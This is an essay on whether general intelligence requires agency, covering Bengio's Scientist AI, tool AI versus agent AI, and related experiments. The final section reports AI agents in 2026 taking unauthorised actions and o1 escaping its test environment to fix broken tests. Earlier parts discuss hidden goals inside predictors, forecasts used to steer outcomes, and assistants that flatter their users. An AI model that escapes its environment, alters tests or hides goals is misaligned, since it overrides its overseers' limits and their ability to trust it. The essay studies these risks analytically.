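The claim that intelligence requires agency could be true even if someone's definition of intelligence is biased towards humans. Suppose a woman who has seen only a few fires, all of them burning wood, concludes that fire needs both wood and air. She is wrong about wood but right about air. A critic who points out how few fires she has seen shows that she needs better evidence, but not which belief is mistaken. Similarly, the charge of anthropocentrism removes one reason for thinking that intelligence requires agency, namely that all generally intelligent humans are agents, but it doesn't provide an example of general intelligence without agency.

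The oracle is supposed to be an example of general intelligence without agency, but the case for calling it intelligent rests on an intuition. Chen and colleagues say that people would regard a system that accurately answered any question as profoundly intelligent. They probably would, though people attribute minds very freely. Block recalls a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for key words, so a remark about someone's father might produce the question "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

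Someone imagining the oracle may also add details that aren't in the description. They can easily picture a wise person behind a curtain who is curious about the question and wants to get it right. The intuition that this person is intelligent is no evidence about whether a system without wants would be. To avoid this mistake, people would have to imagine how the oracle finds its answers, and the comparison with Delphi doesn't help them do that.

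An oracle that answers every question without agency might be impossible, even if people can imagine one. They can also imagine a lamp that burns forever without fuel, and they would call it a lamp, but that doesn't show that it is possible. Suppose someone asks the oracle what causes a new disease. If nobody has collected the necessary evidence, reasoning alone won't produce a reliable answer. Somebody has to decide which experiments to do, and an oracle that ran its own laboratory would be choosing actions based on what it expected them to reveal.

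The oracle might instead tell the questioner which experiment would be most informative and wait for the result. The oracle would do the reasoning, while the questioner would decide whether the answer was worth the trouble and carry out the experiment. This would be slower than an automated laboratory, but it isn't obvious that the oracle would be less intelligent. Someone who claims that intelligence requires agency needs to identify a question that the oracle couldn't answer even with this help, and explain why having its own goals would enable it to answer.

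Intuitions are better evidence about the meaning of a word than about what can exist. If competent speakers would call the oracle intelligent while knowing that it never starts anything and wants nothing, then the ordinary meaning of "intelligent" probably doesn't include initiative or independent goals, which counts against the definitional reading of the claim. The constitutive reading, that nothing could think without being an agent, is about how thinking works, so ordinary usage can't refute it. A stronger counterexample would specify how a system learns and calculates its answers, and show that it never chooses an answer for the effect it will have.

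## A predictor designed to have no goals: Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has proposed an AI system with broad knowledge and no goals. He calls it Scientist AI because he wants it to explain the world as a theoretical scientist does, without trying to change it. Unlike the imaginary oracle, Scientist AI has a proposed method for learning and calculating its answers, so people can check each step for agency.

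Bengio's main concern is that AI agents will pursue goals nobody intended and resist human control. His proposal is an alternative to such agents only if a system without agency can be intelligent enough to help with research and to judge the actions AI agents are about to take.

### Three pillars of agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and twelve co-authors describe three pillars of agency: intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions open to a system), and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They call a system agentic only if it has all three. They argue that an AI also needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most such disasters. A self-driving car, for example, has goals and can act, but it knows too little about anything except driving to be much of a threat.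 As a precaution, they restrict two pillars instead of one in Scientist AI, which would be intelligent but have no goals and do nothing except report probabilities.

Restricting an agent's affordances seems to make it weaker without making it less of an agent. A prisoner in solitary confinement can do very little, but she still chooses her actions for their expected outcomes. A system that answers questions also keeps one large affordance, because people act on its answers. So the claim that Scientist AI lacks agency depends mainly on its having no goals. The paper sets a strict standard for having no goals. Under it, a program trained to sort photographs already has a preference if its developers count mistakes about cats as twice as bad as mistakes about dogs.

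This scheme treats intelligence as one part of agency. That assumes a system could have intelligence without the other parts, and the design has to show how.

### Turning claims into records

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design in more detail. Suppose someone asks the system whether a certain bank will run out of cash by the end of March. (The bank and its figures are made up.)

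If the training data includes a blog post claiming that a bank is insolvent, a language model learns to write as an alarmed blogger would. In Scientist AI, an automatic process would first turn the post into the record "On 3 March this blogger wrote that the bank is insolvent", which is true even if the bank is sound. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the process would record only that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would enter the data as plain facts.

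This step, called epistemic contextualisation, is meant partly to keep out the human motives that language models pick up from text. The Predictor, the central part of Scientist AI, would have to explain why people write that they don't want to die, rather than imitate them.

### From records to a probability

The Predictor takes a statement *y* and background information *x*, and returns Q(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true given *x*. Developers train it to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by adjusting the starting weights of all possible explanations to fit the data, as Solomonoff's predictor does.

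Suppose that 1 per cent of similar banks are insolvent, and that the blogger would write his post with a probability of 50 per cent if this bank were insolvent and 2 per cent if it were sound. Then the probability that it is insolvent, given the post, is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.20

A component called the Explainer proposes statements that might help to answer a question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. Whenever the data records that somebody claimed something, the Explainer has to include the claim itself as one of the statements. If people have said that a bank is insolvent, for example, the Predictor has to estimate whether it is insolvent, as well as whether people say so. If the Predictor puts the chance of insolvency at 20 per cent, and an insolvent bank has a 60 per cent chance of running out of cash by the end of March while a sound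 one has a 1 per cent chance, then the chance that this bank runs out by then is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 13 per cent.

Nothing in this calculation favours the bank's survival or its failure. The method is general because the statements can be about anything that people can express in words, mathematics or code. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good enough Predictor would keep all the predictive knowledge of a language model, because it could estimate the probability of each possible next word in any unfinished text. They say they have not tested whether training can achieve this.

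Outside science, almost all the data would be claims, so the Predictor would rarely be given the facts they are about. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually turn out to be the best explanation of what people say. If the bank is insolvent, that could explain the blog post, a worried letter from an auditor and a sudden resignation. The assumption is plausible in this case, but where nearly everyone shares a mistake, the mistake may be hard to distinguish from a fact. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers would have to test the assumption.

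### Training that ignores consequences

Developers of chatbots usually reward answers that people like. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded to develop his design, argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that this trains models to "care" about the consequences of their outputs, which leads to flattery and unintended goals. Bengio and his colleagues instead propose consequence-invariant training, which never rewards, penalises or selects a Predictor because of the effects its answers would have.

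For example, suppose developers have two versions of the Predictor that are equally far from the correct posterior, but one gives a higher probability that a certain bank will fail. If they published that version's forecast, depositors would rush to withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. The developers must not prefer that version for this reason, even though choosing the forecaster with the best track record sounds like good practice. They have to train and select the Predictor using a fixed set of past records, and they can use what happens after release only as data for a later Predictor. A company that kept the versions its customers liked best would also break this rule, so the rule would have to apply to managers as well as engineers.

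The Predictor can still forecast the consequences of its own answers. For example, it can learn that gloomy forecasts cause bank runs, even though its training doesn't reward it for causing or preventing them.

The mathematical version of the rule requires training to treat two possible futures alike if they were equally probable given the past. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a number that moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step right equals the published forecast when that forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent, so any forecast in that range is correct. A forecaster with the goal of getting the number to +5 could forecast a 75 per cent chance of a step right whenever the number was below 5, and a 25 per cent chance whenever it was above. It would then be steering the number with perfectly accurate forecasts.

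A consequence-invariant predictor couldn't do this, because left and right are mirror images here. If it forecasts a 75 per cent chance of a step right at +3, it must forecast a 75 per cent chance of a step left at −3, which pushes the number away from +5. But it could still steer the number towards 0 from both sides, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They require only the training process to be consequence-invariant, since a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. So the condition removes an important source of goals, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished Predictor has none.

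### Forecasts that make themselves true

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests avoiding self-fulfilling forecasts by asking the system to assume that its answer will have no effect, for instance because someone deletes it at once. The figure of 13 per cent is such an answer, but it may be wrong once depositors read it. Suppose that publishing any figure below 50 per cent would reassure them and reduce the chance of failure to 10 per cent, while publishing a higher figure would start a run and raise it to 95 per cent. Then either 10 per cent or 95 per cent would be correct if published, but 13 per cent would be wrong because publishing it would reduce the chance to 10 per cent.

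Bengio and colleagues therefore want a published forecast *q* to satisfy

*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(publish *q*))

As in the example of the two lamps, "do" marks something that somebody brings about rather than observes. The equation has two solutions here, and accuracy alone can't determine which to choose. If the Predictor chose one for its effect on the bank, it would be acting as an agent, even though its forecast would be accurate. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold, the ordinary program code around the Predictor. The scaffold has to follow an explicit rule that people can inspect, such as choosing the less harmful forecast.

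The scaffold also includes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a harm specified by the designers by more than a set amount. The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of that harm with and without the answer's release. Suppose the specified harm is the bank's failure. If the system withholds its answer, the odds of failure are about 0.15 to 1. Publishing an answer of 95 per cent would raise them to 19 to 1, roughly 130 times higher, so the guardrail would block it. Publishing 10 per cent would lower the odds, so the guardrail would allow that answer.

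### The safety theorem

Even if the ideal posterior is safe, training may produce an imperfect Predictor that is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even with its guardrail, using it raises the log-odds of the specified harm above a set limit, compared with never giving an answer. Their main theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

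R is defined over the Predictors that could result from setting a network's parameters at random, before any training. These are grouped by how far they are from the posterior, and R is the largest proportion of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply this proportion within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

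The proof is only a few lines long because it assumes most of what it needs. If the proportion in each group starts at R or less, and training multiplies it by at most C, the overall proportion can't exceed C × R. This bound is useful only if C and R are actually small, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can calculate either directly. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

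Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot could harm 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each, but only if its guardrail misjudged all 10,000 exchanges as safe. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the proportion making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

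They offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure may greatly understate the danger, because one flaw can cause many errors. A Predictor that didn't classify emotional dependence as harmful might misclassify all 10,000 exchanges. If one Predictor in 1,000 in some group had this flaw, R would be at least 0.001. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic misunderstanding of this kind would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare.

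The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariant training. Because this training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is a good reason to expect less danger than from training that rewards results, but it doesn't show how large the accidental effect might be.

The argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the data or the starting weights, and that the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over a long period. The second assumption doesn't follow from the safety of each answer, because many small risks can add up. Bengio and colleagues exclude from the argument harm from people who misuse accurate answers, mistakes due to too little data or computing power, and agents built using the Predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how to build such an agent. A program repeatedly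 queries the Predictor about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer and includes the results in its next query.

The theorem is about harm, not agency. A Predictor that biased its answers to promote umbrella sales would have a goal, but it wouldn't count as dangerous unless the designers had listed umbrella sales as a harm.

### A design without a trained system

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the step that turns claims into records, but they don't provide an algorithm for it, and they leave testing to future work. Their claims about accuracy apply as data and computing power grow without limit. The 2025 paper noted that researchers had used its proposed methods of weighing theories only in narrow fields, with theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

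LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI. In September, *AI Safety* (2026) still described the proposal as a set of design requirements. LawZero had apparently not published a trained Scientist AI, or any test of one, by then.

So the design is not yet an example of general intelligence without agency. It is still more useful than the comparison with Delphi, because we can ask someone who thinks intelligence requires agency which step of the design would fail without it. A partial test may be possible before anyone builds the whole system. Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further with their method to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

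### Experiments and tools

Critics may say that gathering evidence requires agency, because a capable system has to run experiments, search for information and adapt to what it finds. Bengio and colleagues reply that the part of a system that acts can be separate from the part that predicts. The scaffold could search a database or run a simulation to make an answer more accurate, and the Predictor would then treat the result as information. Training would not reward the Predictor for any other effects of the search.

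Choosing a good experiment can also be a matter of prediction, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains. The best experiment is the one expected to reduce uncertainty most. If the bank has a 20 per cent chance of being insolvent, the uncertainty in bits is

−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72

An audit that always revealed the truth would remove all 0.72 bits of uncertainty, while a survey of customers who know nothing about the bank's accounts would remove none. The Predictor's probabilities are enough to show that the audit is better, and people could then decide whether to do it.

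This works for a short list of experiments, but a scientist could run far too many to list. The paper therefore proposes training a separate generator to suggest informative ones. The generator would be closer to an agent than the Predictor is, because training would favour suggestions that were expected to produce more information. It might, for instance, suggest tampering with the source of the information. The paper proposes ruling out such suggestions and using Scientist AI to check the rest. The generator would still only make suggestions, so it wouldn't need initiative or any interest in whether people followed them.

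Critics also say that a system without agency would lose out to agents, and Bengio and colleagues say much less in reply to this. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions may discover methods that nobody would have thought to ask about. They rule out this kind of training for the Predictor and leave the design of a full agent with tools to later work. Their reply therefore reasonably answers the constitutive claim, but the practical claim, which also appears in the older debate about "tool AI", remains open.

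### Planning inside the Predictor

A different objection is that a Predictor might need goal-directed computation to predict people. Suppose it is asked what a bank director who seems to be hiding losses will do next. To answer well, the Predictor may have to work out how he could best hide them. Similarly, it could hardly predict a chess champion's moves without being able to find good moves. Some AI safety researchers fear that such a search for ways to achieve a goal could begin to control a system's own answers.

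The Predictor can work out a plan without being an agent, just as it could list ways for the sand-counting machine to avoid being switched off without being one. It would use the director's best plan only to estimate what he will do. It would be an agent if it chose its answer to help him escape or to get him caught.

Bengio and his co-authors give several reasons why a hidden goal is unlikely to take control. The Predictor would keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't simply store a long-term plan and continue it later. Training also penalises answers that differ from the posterior, as slanted answers would. The 2025 paper adds that a theory of the world with a hidden agenda takes more bits to describe, and even ten extra bits would reduce its starting weight by a factor of 1,024.

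The last of these reasons is weaker than it looks, because a theory that predicts people well already has to describe how they plan. Adding a hidden agent might require only a new goal and a link between the planning and the answers, which could take relatively few bits. Bengio and colleagues also hope that the Explainer's statements would expose a hidden agent, but they concede that the network might contain beliefs it can't express in words. They don't claim to have ruled this out, and rely on the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare.

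If no hidden goal takes control, the Predictor would have most of the abilities an agent needs, including the ability to plan, but it wouldn't use them to choose its answers based on the effects they would have. This supports the view that intelligence doesn't require agency. It also means very little might separate a highly intelligent predictor from an agent.

### Agency in the scaffold

A sceptic could say that Bengio has only moved the agency to another part of the system. The scaffold publishes 10 per cent instead of 95 per cent because of the expected effect on the bank, so it chooses an action for its expected outcome. Bengio and colleagues accept that the system as a whole may be agentic even if the Predictor is not.

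But in the bank example, the scaffold adds almost no intelligence, much like the routine that chose between the slot machine's levers. Without the scaffold, the Predictor could still estimate whether the bank is insolvent, explain that estimate and predict how much an audit would reveal. If the Predictor could do this in every field, the system's agency would be in a simple part that its intelligence didn't depend on.

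The answer would be different if the scaffold contained a capable agent. *AI Safety* describes an agentic scaffold that proposes a software patch, whose consequences the Predictor then forecasts. If an agent worked out the patch, the system's success would not show that intelligence is possible without agency. The Predictor's part could still be impressive, though. According to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards. A Predictor that met this requirement would have to understand the patch about as well as the agent that wrote it.

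Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold would supply "any required agency (e.g., for creative thought)". This favours the sceptic, because if creative thought requires agency, the Predictor alone would lack an important part of general intelligence. But their design gives a reason to doubt that it does. The Explainer has to propose hypotheses that explain the data, and some of them could be new. Finding a new explanation for old observations is creative, and it doesn't require choosing actions for their effects on the world.

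Researchers could test how much agency contributes by giving a trained Predictor and Explainer unfamiliar scientific problems, first with a scaffold that only follows simple rules and then with one that includes a capable agent. If the system found good new hypotheses only with the agent's help, that would be evidence that agency contributes to the thinking itself.

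## One language model, as answerer and as agent

Developers already run language models both as systems that only answer and as agents that carry out long jobs. Comparing them tests the practical reading, in which systems without agency will be less capable or will lose out to systems that act.

### From predictor to agent

Suppose a bakery's online order form has stopped working, and the baker turns to three systems built from one language model.

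The first is a base model. Developers make it by pre-training, which means training a network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. If the baker types "My order form stopped working yesterday", the base model may continue the complaint or write a reply from an imagined forum, since both are likely continuations, but it isn't trying to fix the form in either case.

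The second is a chat assistant. Developers make it by post-training the base model, usually by showing it good answers and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answer people prefer. The assistant asks what the baker changed yesterday and lists the likely faults.

The third is an agent, which consists of the assistant and a scaffold. The scaffold works in a loop:

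1. It gives the model the goal, a list of tools and any saved notes.
2. The model produces text, which may include a command, such as one to open a file.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text.
4. It calls the model again with the longer text, and continues until the model reports that it has finished or the job reaches a limit on time or money.

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the computer scientist Ian Foster (2026) describes the model as a stateless inference engine and the agent as a persistent loop around it. "Stateless" means the model itself keeps nothing from one call to the next.

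| | Base model | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Predicting text | Also giving answers people prefer | The same, often with practice on long tasks |
| What the baker gets | More text like hers | Advice | A repaired form, if all goes well |
| State between calls | None | The conversation | The conversation, files and notes |
| Source of the goal | None | The baker's question | The baker's instruction |

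Post-training changes the weights, so the base model and the assistant are, strictly speaking, two versions of one model. But the assistant and the agent can have identical weights. The same line, "replace the old payment code", is advice if a program shows it to the baker and an action if a scaffold carries it out.

Foster lists four properties of agents: they persist, decide when to act, pursue goals, and work in settings that nobody has fully described in advance. He points out that each has precedents in ordinary software. For example, background programs have long started tasks unprompted. An engineer could give the bakery's agent initiative by adding a timer that makes it check the form every morning. Foster thinks the new part is that the system works out a course of action after someone states the goal, instead of following a plan a programmer wrote beforehand.

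In the bakery, ordinary code supplies the persistence and could supply the initiative, while the model finds the fault. This suggests that neither persistence nor initiative is part of the intelligence. Goal-directedness is harder to separate from it, because the model chooses each command for what it expects the command to do.

### Simulated characters

A base model can write as though it had goals. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains how to make such a model converse without reinforcement learning. An engineer writes an introduction describing a helpful assistant, adds some sample dialogue, and has a program alternate the user's words with the model's. The most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would say, so the model plays that part.

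"Role play with large language models" (Shanahan et al., 2023) builds on an idea it credits to a writer known as Janus (2022), that the model is a simulator and the characters it produces are simulacra. Its best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person asks the system to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The system doesn't choose an object at the start. It only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the person gives up, the system names an object that fits those answers. If the person then regenerates that reply, the system may name a different object that fits equally well.

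Shanahan and colleagues say that the model never settles on a single character. They hold that the simulator has no agency, beliefs or goals, though a character may appear to have all three. A base model continuing a detective story, for example, can write the murderer's lies as well as the detective's deductions without favouring either character.

If this is right, a base model knows a lot about how people pursue goals but has no goals of its own. It would then show that knowledge can be separated from goals, but it would not be a very useful answerer. If people on the internet usually get a question wrong, a base model may give the wrong answer because it is the likely one. Developers have to prompt or train the model to give its best answer instead of a typical one.

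Shanahan and colleagues also acknowledge that the distinction between role-playing an agent and being one matters less once a system can affect the world, for instance by sending email. Their account is about base models and may not fit a model trained with reinforcement learning, because that training can make some behaviors much more stable than a role.

### A cost of training models to act

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that this further training had made some models worse at prediction. The paper compared two families of base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions that had been through RLHF. It measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 0.1 would have a perplexity of 10, and at 0.2 it would have a perplexity of 5.

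The RLHF versions did worse on all nine collections of text, including conversations with chat assistants, which resemble what RLHF had trained them to produce. Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on text like that in the tests, but the RLHF versions still did worse. This suggests that the loss wasn't superficial, though Li and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out that it was.

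They also asked for 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts. RLHF models' answers to the same prompt tended to share long phrases in the same order, with different wording in between. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60 per cent of the answers to a prompt. When continuing their own text, RLHF models gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models.

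Li and colleagues think these shared phrases help a model to write long answers. A base model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so it can easily go astray. If each of 1,000 tokens had a 0.1 per cent chance of being a serious mistake, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

In practice, one mistake makes others more likely, because the model continues the text that contains it. A model can reduce this risk by keeping to phrases it can reliably continue. It can then better predict what it will write next, but it no longer represents the full variety of what people write. Li and colleagues argue that a model of fixed size will always face some trade-off of this kind, because it needs a predictable future to act well but must represent all the real uncertainty to predict well.

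These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, the study covered only one way of training them to act, and the argument that the trade-off is unavoidable is not a proof. A model that predicts arbitrary text less well is also not necessarily less intelligent. For example, users of an assistant have little need for it to predict a stranger's next spelling mistake. But the study does show that adding agency to a model can make it worse at predicting text, and Li and colleagues suggest combining a predictor with an agent that consults it. Scientist AI divides the work in a similar way.

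### Karnofsky's tool AI

People argued about whether AI should answer or act long before chat assistants existed. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, the research group where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked, for assuming that a general AI would have to be an agent. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument.

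Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best. If the driver dislikes that route, she can ask for another, and the program has no reason to trick her into accepting the first. He says that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then describes that action to a person, whereas the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate these steps, they can always build the tool.

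He distinguished this from an oracle that is really an agent locked in a box and might want to get out. A tool doesn't want anything. If it needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why, and leave the decision to people.

Yudkowsky had argued earlier that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals "in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan what to learn and find good answers among a vast number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that existing software already does powerful searches as a tool. His example, Google Maps, does discard bad routes without having the goal of getting anyone to their destination, but planning a route is much easier than deciding how to investigate a new disease. Yudkowsky's claim is more plausible for open-ended problems, which Karnofsky's example doesn't cover.

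A commenter on the post made fun of the distinction by imagining a program that works out how to bring about peace on earth and then prompts the user to press Enter. The joke has a serious point, because someone who approves a plan they can't understand isn't exercising much control.

Language models support Karnofsky's claim that the same system can either describe an action or carry it out, since a developer can switch between the two by changing the scaffold. He was less accurate in expecting tools to be the default, because developers now deliberately build agents too. Unlike Google Maps, a chat assistant may flatter its users, because its training rewards answers people like.

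### Branwen's reply

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later updated) that agents would beat tools commercially and intellectually.

The commercial argument is that people slow machines down. Suppose a model takes ten minutes to draft a repair to some software and a programmer takes ten minutes to check it. If the next model is 100 times as fast, the whole job takes 10.1 minutes instead of 20. In general, the job speeds up by a factor of

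1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

where *h* is the share of the original time that the person takes and *s* is how many times faster the machine becomes. With *h* at one half, the job can never become more than twice as fast, however good the machine is. A company can go further only by removing the check, and it gains more from doing so as its models improve.

Branwen adds that people sometimes make the result worse. In advanced chess, where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of their human members' mistakes. He also points out that people usually want a result, such as reaching a destination, rather than advice about how to get it, such as excellent directions.

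Events have largely supported this argument. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Foster reports that a growing number of deployed AI systems are agents. But he also describes their recurring failures: they use up resources without limit, hostile text can redirect them, and people can't easily follow their actions over long periods. A firm that has to guard against these failures may decide that the checker's ten minutes are worth paying for.

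Even if every firm chose agents, this wouldn't show that answerers are less intelligent. To show that, Branwen needs his other argument, which is that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose what to compute and what to learn from.

Suppose a potter wants to know the temperature above which a glaze cracks, somewhere between 0 and 1,024 degrees. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, each test halves it, and ten tests narrow it to one degree because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If someone else fires pots at random temperatures, she may need a thousand or more results to be as precise. Branwen cites theoretical results in which choosing the data similarly reduces the amount needed, from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. He also gives the example of AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that first learned to predict people's moves at Go, then went from professional to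 superhuman strength by playing against itself.

Similar evidence now exists for language models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised one model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The training rewarded correct final answers, and the model learned to reason for longer and to go back over its work.

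This supports Branwen's claim that learning from the results of one's own attempts can be very valuable. But the finished model could still be an answerer. It was goal-directed in a limited sense, because it chose reasoning steps that tended to lead to the right answer, but it did nothing until someone posed a problem and did not use the answer for any further purpose. The evidence favours a practical version of the developmental reading, that systems learn more efficiently by acting, over the claim that a system must keep acting to be intelligent.

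Branwen also uses "action" broadly enough to include attention, the mechanism by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Base models have attention too, so if attention counts as agency, the claim that intelligence benefits from agency becomes nearly trivial.

He offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can choose to only answer, so it can match any tool when actions don't help and beat it when they do. He notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is pointless. The proof works for an ideal agent with unlimited capacity, but Li and colleagues found that real models became worse predictors when developers trained them to act. The proof also covers only what an agent is able to answer. In the game that rewards a guess of "two" however the coins fall, an agent that can report the true number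 still has a reason to say "two".

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler proposed a third position in 2019, several years before his essay arguing that AI systems don't need wants. His slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, start from the observation that AI research and development consists of tasks that people can automate. As developers automate more of them, AI helps produce better AI. The eventual result would be a comprehensive set of services, including one that develops new services when people need them. In his view, that last service is already general intelligence, so nobody has to build a single agent that can do everything.

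In the accompanying report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler says that researchers based their usual picture of superintelligence on an idealised model of human decision-makers. He doesn't deny that people will build agents, but in a passage that Pablo (2022) quotes on the Effective Altruism Forum, he describes them as one class of product among others, not as necessary to drive progress.

According to Branwen's essay, Drexler predicts that narrow tools will win commercially despite the benefits of agency. That has not happened, because a single language model can now translate, write software and explain a contract. But the idea that agency is an optional product fits current practice well. The bakery can buy advice or a repair from the same company, and the same model may provide both.

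A collection of services may not be generally intelligent without an agent to direct it. When a problem is unfamiliar, something has to recognise which services would help, combine them and notice when the combination fails. A model could do this by recommending a plan and waiting for a person to report the results, as an oracle could with experiments, but people would still have to do a lot of work that they would gladly hand over. Drexler's model therefore shows how general capability could exist without a general agent, but people might build the agent anyway for the commercial reasons Branwen gives.

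### State supplied from outside

Long tasks also require some kind of persistence. ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games whose rules and aims players have to discover, gives unusually direct evidence about which kind. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses, or scaffolds for running a test. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing context.

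A model's context is the text it receives in a single call. A long game produces a lot of text, much of which is useless later, so context management means deciding what to keep, shorten or leave out. If the model learns on the first level that red doors open only after it presses a blue switch, that fact has to be in the context on the fifth level, or the model will have to discover it again.

The difference of 37 percentage points seems to come largely from how the surrounding software handled stored information. It doesn't reflect a better model released later, because the Foundation published both scores on the same day. This suggests that a system can get much of the persistence it needs from ordinary code, without any drive to keep existing. H.M. could reason well but forgot each task when he turned to the next, and he too would have managed better with an assistant who kept good notes.

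Stored state can also replace something that looks more like a mental commitment. Shanahan and colleagues mention that a system playing twenty questions could write down an object where the user can't see it. If the system writes "giraffe", it will name a giraffe however many times the user regenerates the reply.

But the two scores don't show how much of the credit belongs to the model. If it wrote its own notes, it used intelligence to judge what would matter later. If engineers devised rules that happened to suit these games, some of the intelligence was theirs. The test also can't show that agency is unnecessary, because players have to try actions to learn their effects. If a person pressed the keys on the model's advice, the model would lose its operational autonomy but would still choose moves for what they were likely to reveal.

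It remains disputed whether supplied state is enough for general intelligence. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, the lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi (2026) doubts that larger models alone will achieve it and lists 23 structural constraints that a generally intelligent system would have to satisfy. To avoid mistaking human traits for requirements, Bakshi includes a property only if a system without it couldn't acquire and use competence in some significant class of fields.

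Of the three kinds of persistence, stored state passes this test, because nobody could complete a long proof without some record of the earlier steps. A drive to keep existing seems to fail it. If a hospital plans to replace a diagnostic model on Friday, the model can diagnose patients just as well on Thursday whether or not it has a preference about being replaced.

Continued learning is the difficult case. Notes can record that a customer has moved or that a method has failed, and a model can use them without any change to its weights. But some skills are hard to write down. Excellent notes on Swedish grammar don't make a person fluent in Swedish, and a model might have the same trouble with a new field of mathematics that takes years of practice to master. Developers could retrain the model from time to time, as Drexler proposes for fleets of robots. It would then acquire the skill, but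 only with their help.

Bakshi also draws on law to ask what a system must be like to take part in institutions instead of serving as a tool in them. This could provide a stronger argument for continuity, because a promise made in January binds the same person in June, and something that didn't last as one individual couldn't keep it. Yet a system could draft a contract, find its loopholes and predict how a court would read it without being able to owe anyone money. Owing money is a legal status, and it would be part of general intelligence only if the definition included social standing as well as competence.

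### Overreach and independent goals

In 2026, AI agents at several companies took actions that nobody had authorised. An agent can break rules by pursuing an assigned goal too far, although some people see such behaviour as a sign that agents are developing goals of their own.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, gives an earlier example of an AI taking initiative, in which OpenAI's model o1 got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This was resourceful, and it shows why a strong agent needs secure limits. But o1 was already working on a task that people had set, so it didn't show initiative in the sense of starting without a request.

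Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by withdrawing the agent's task, or giving it an unrelated one, and checking whether it still tries to get the same kind of access. Continued attempts would suggest that the agent has some purpose of its own, while stopping would suggest that it was overdoing the original task.

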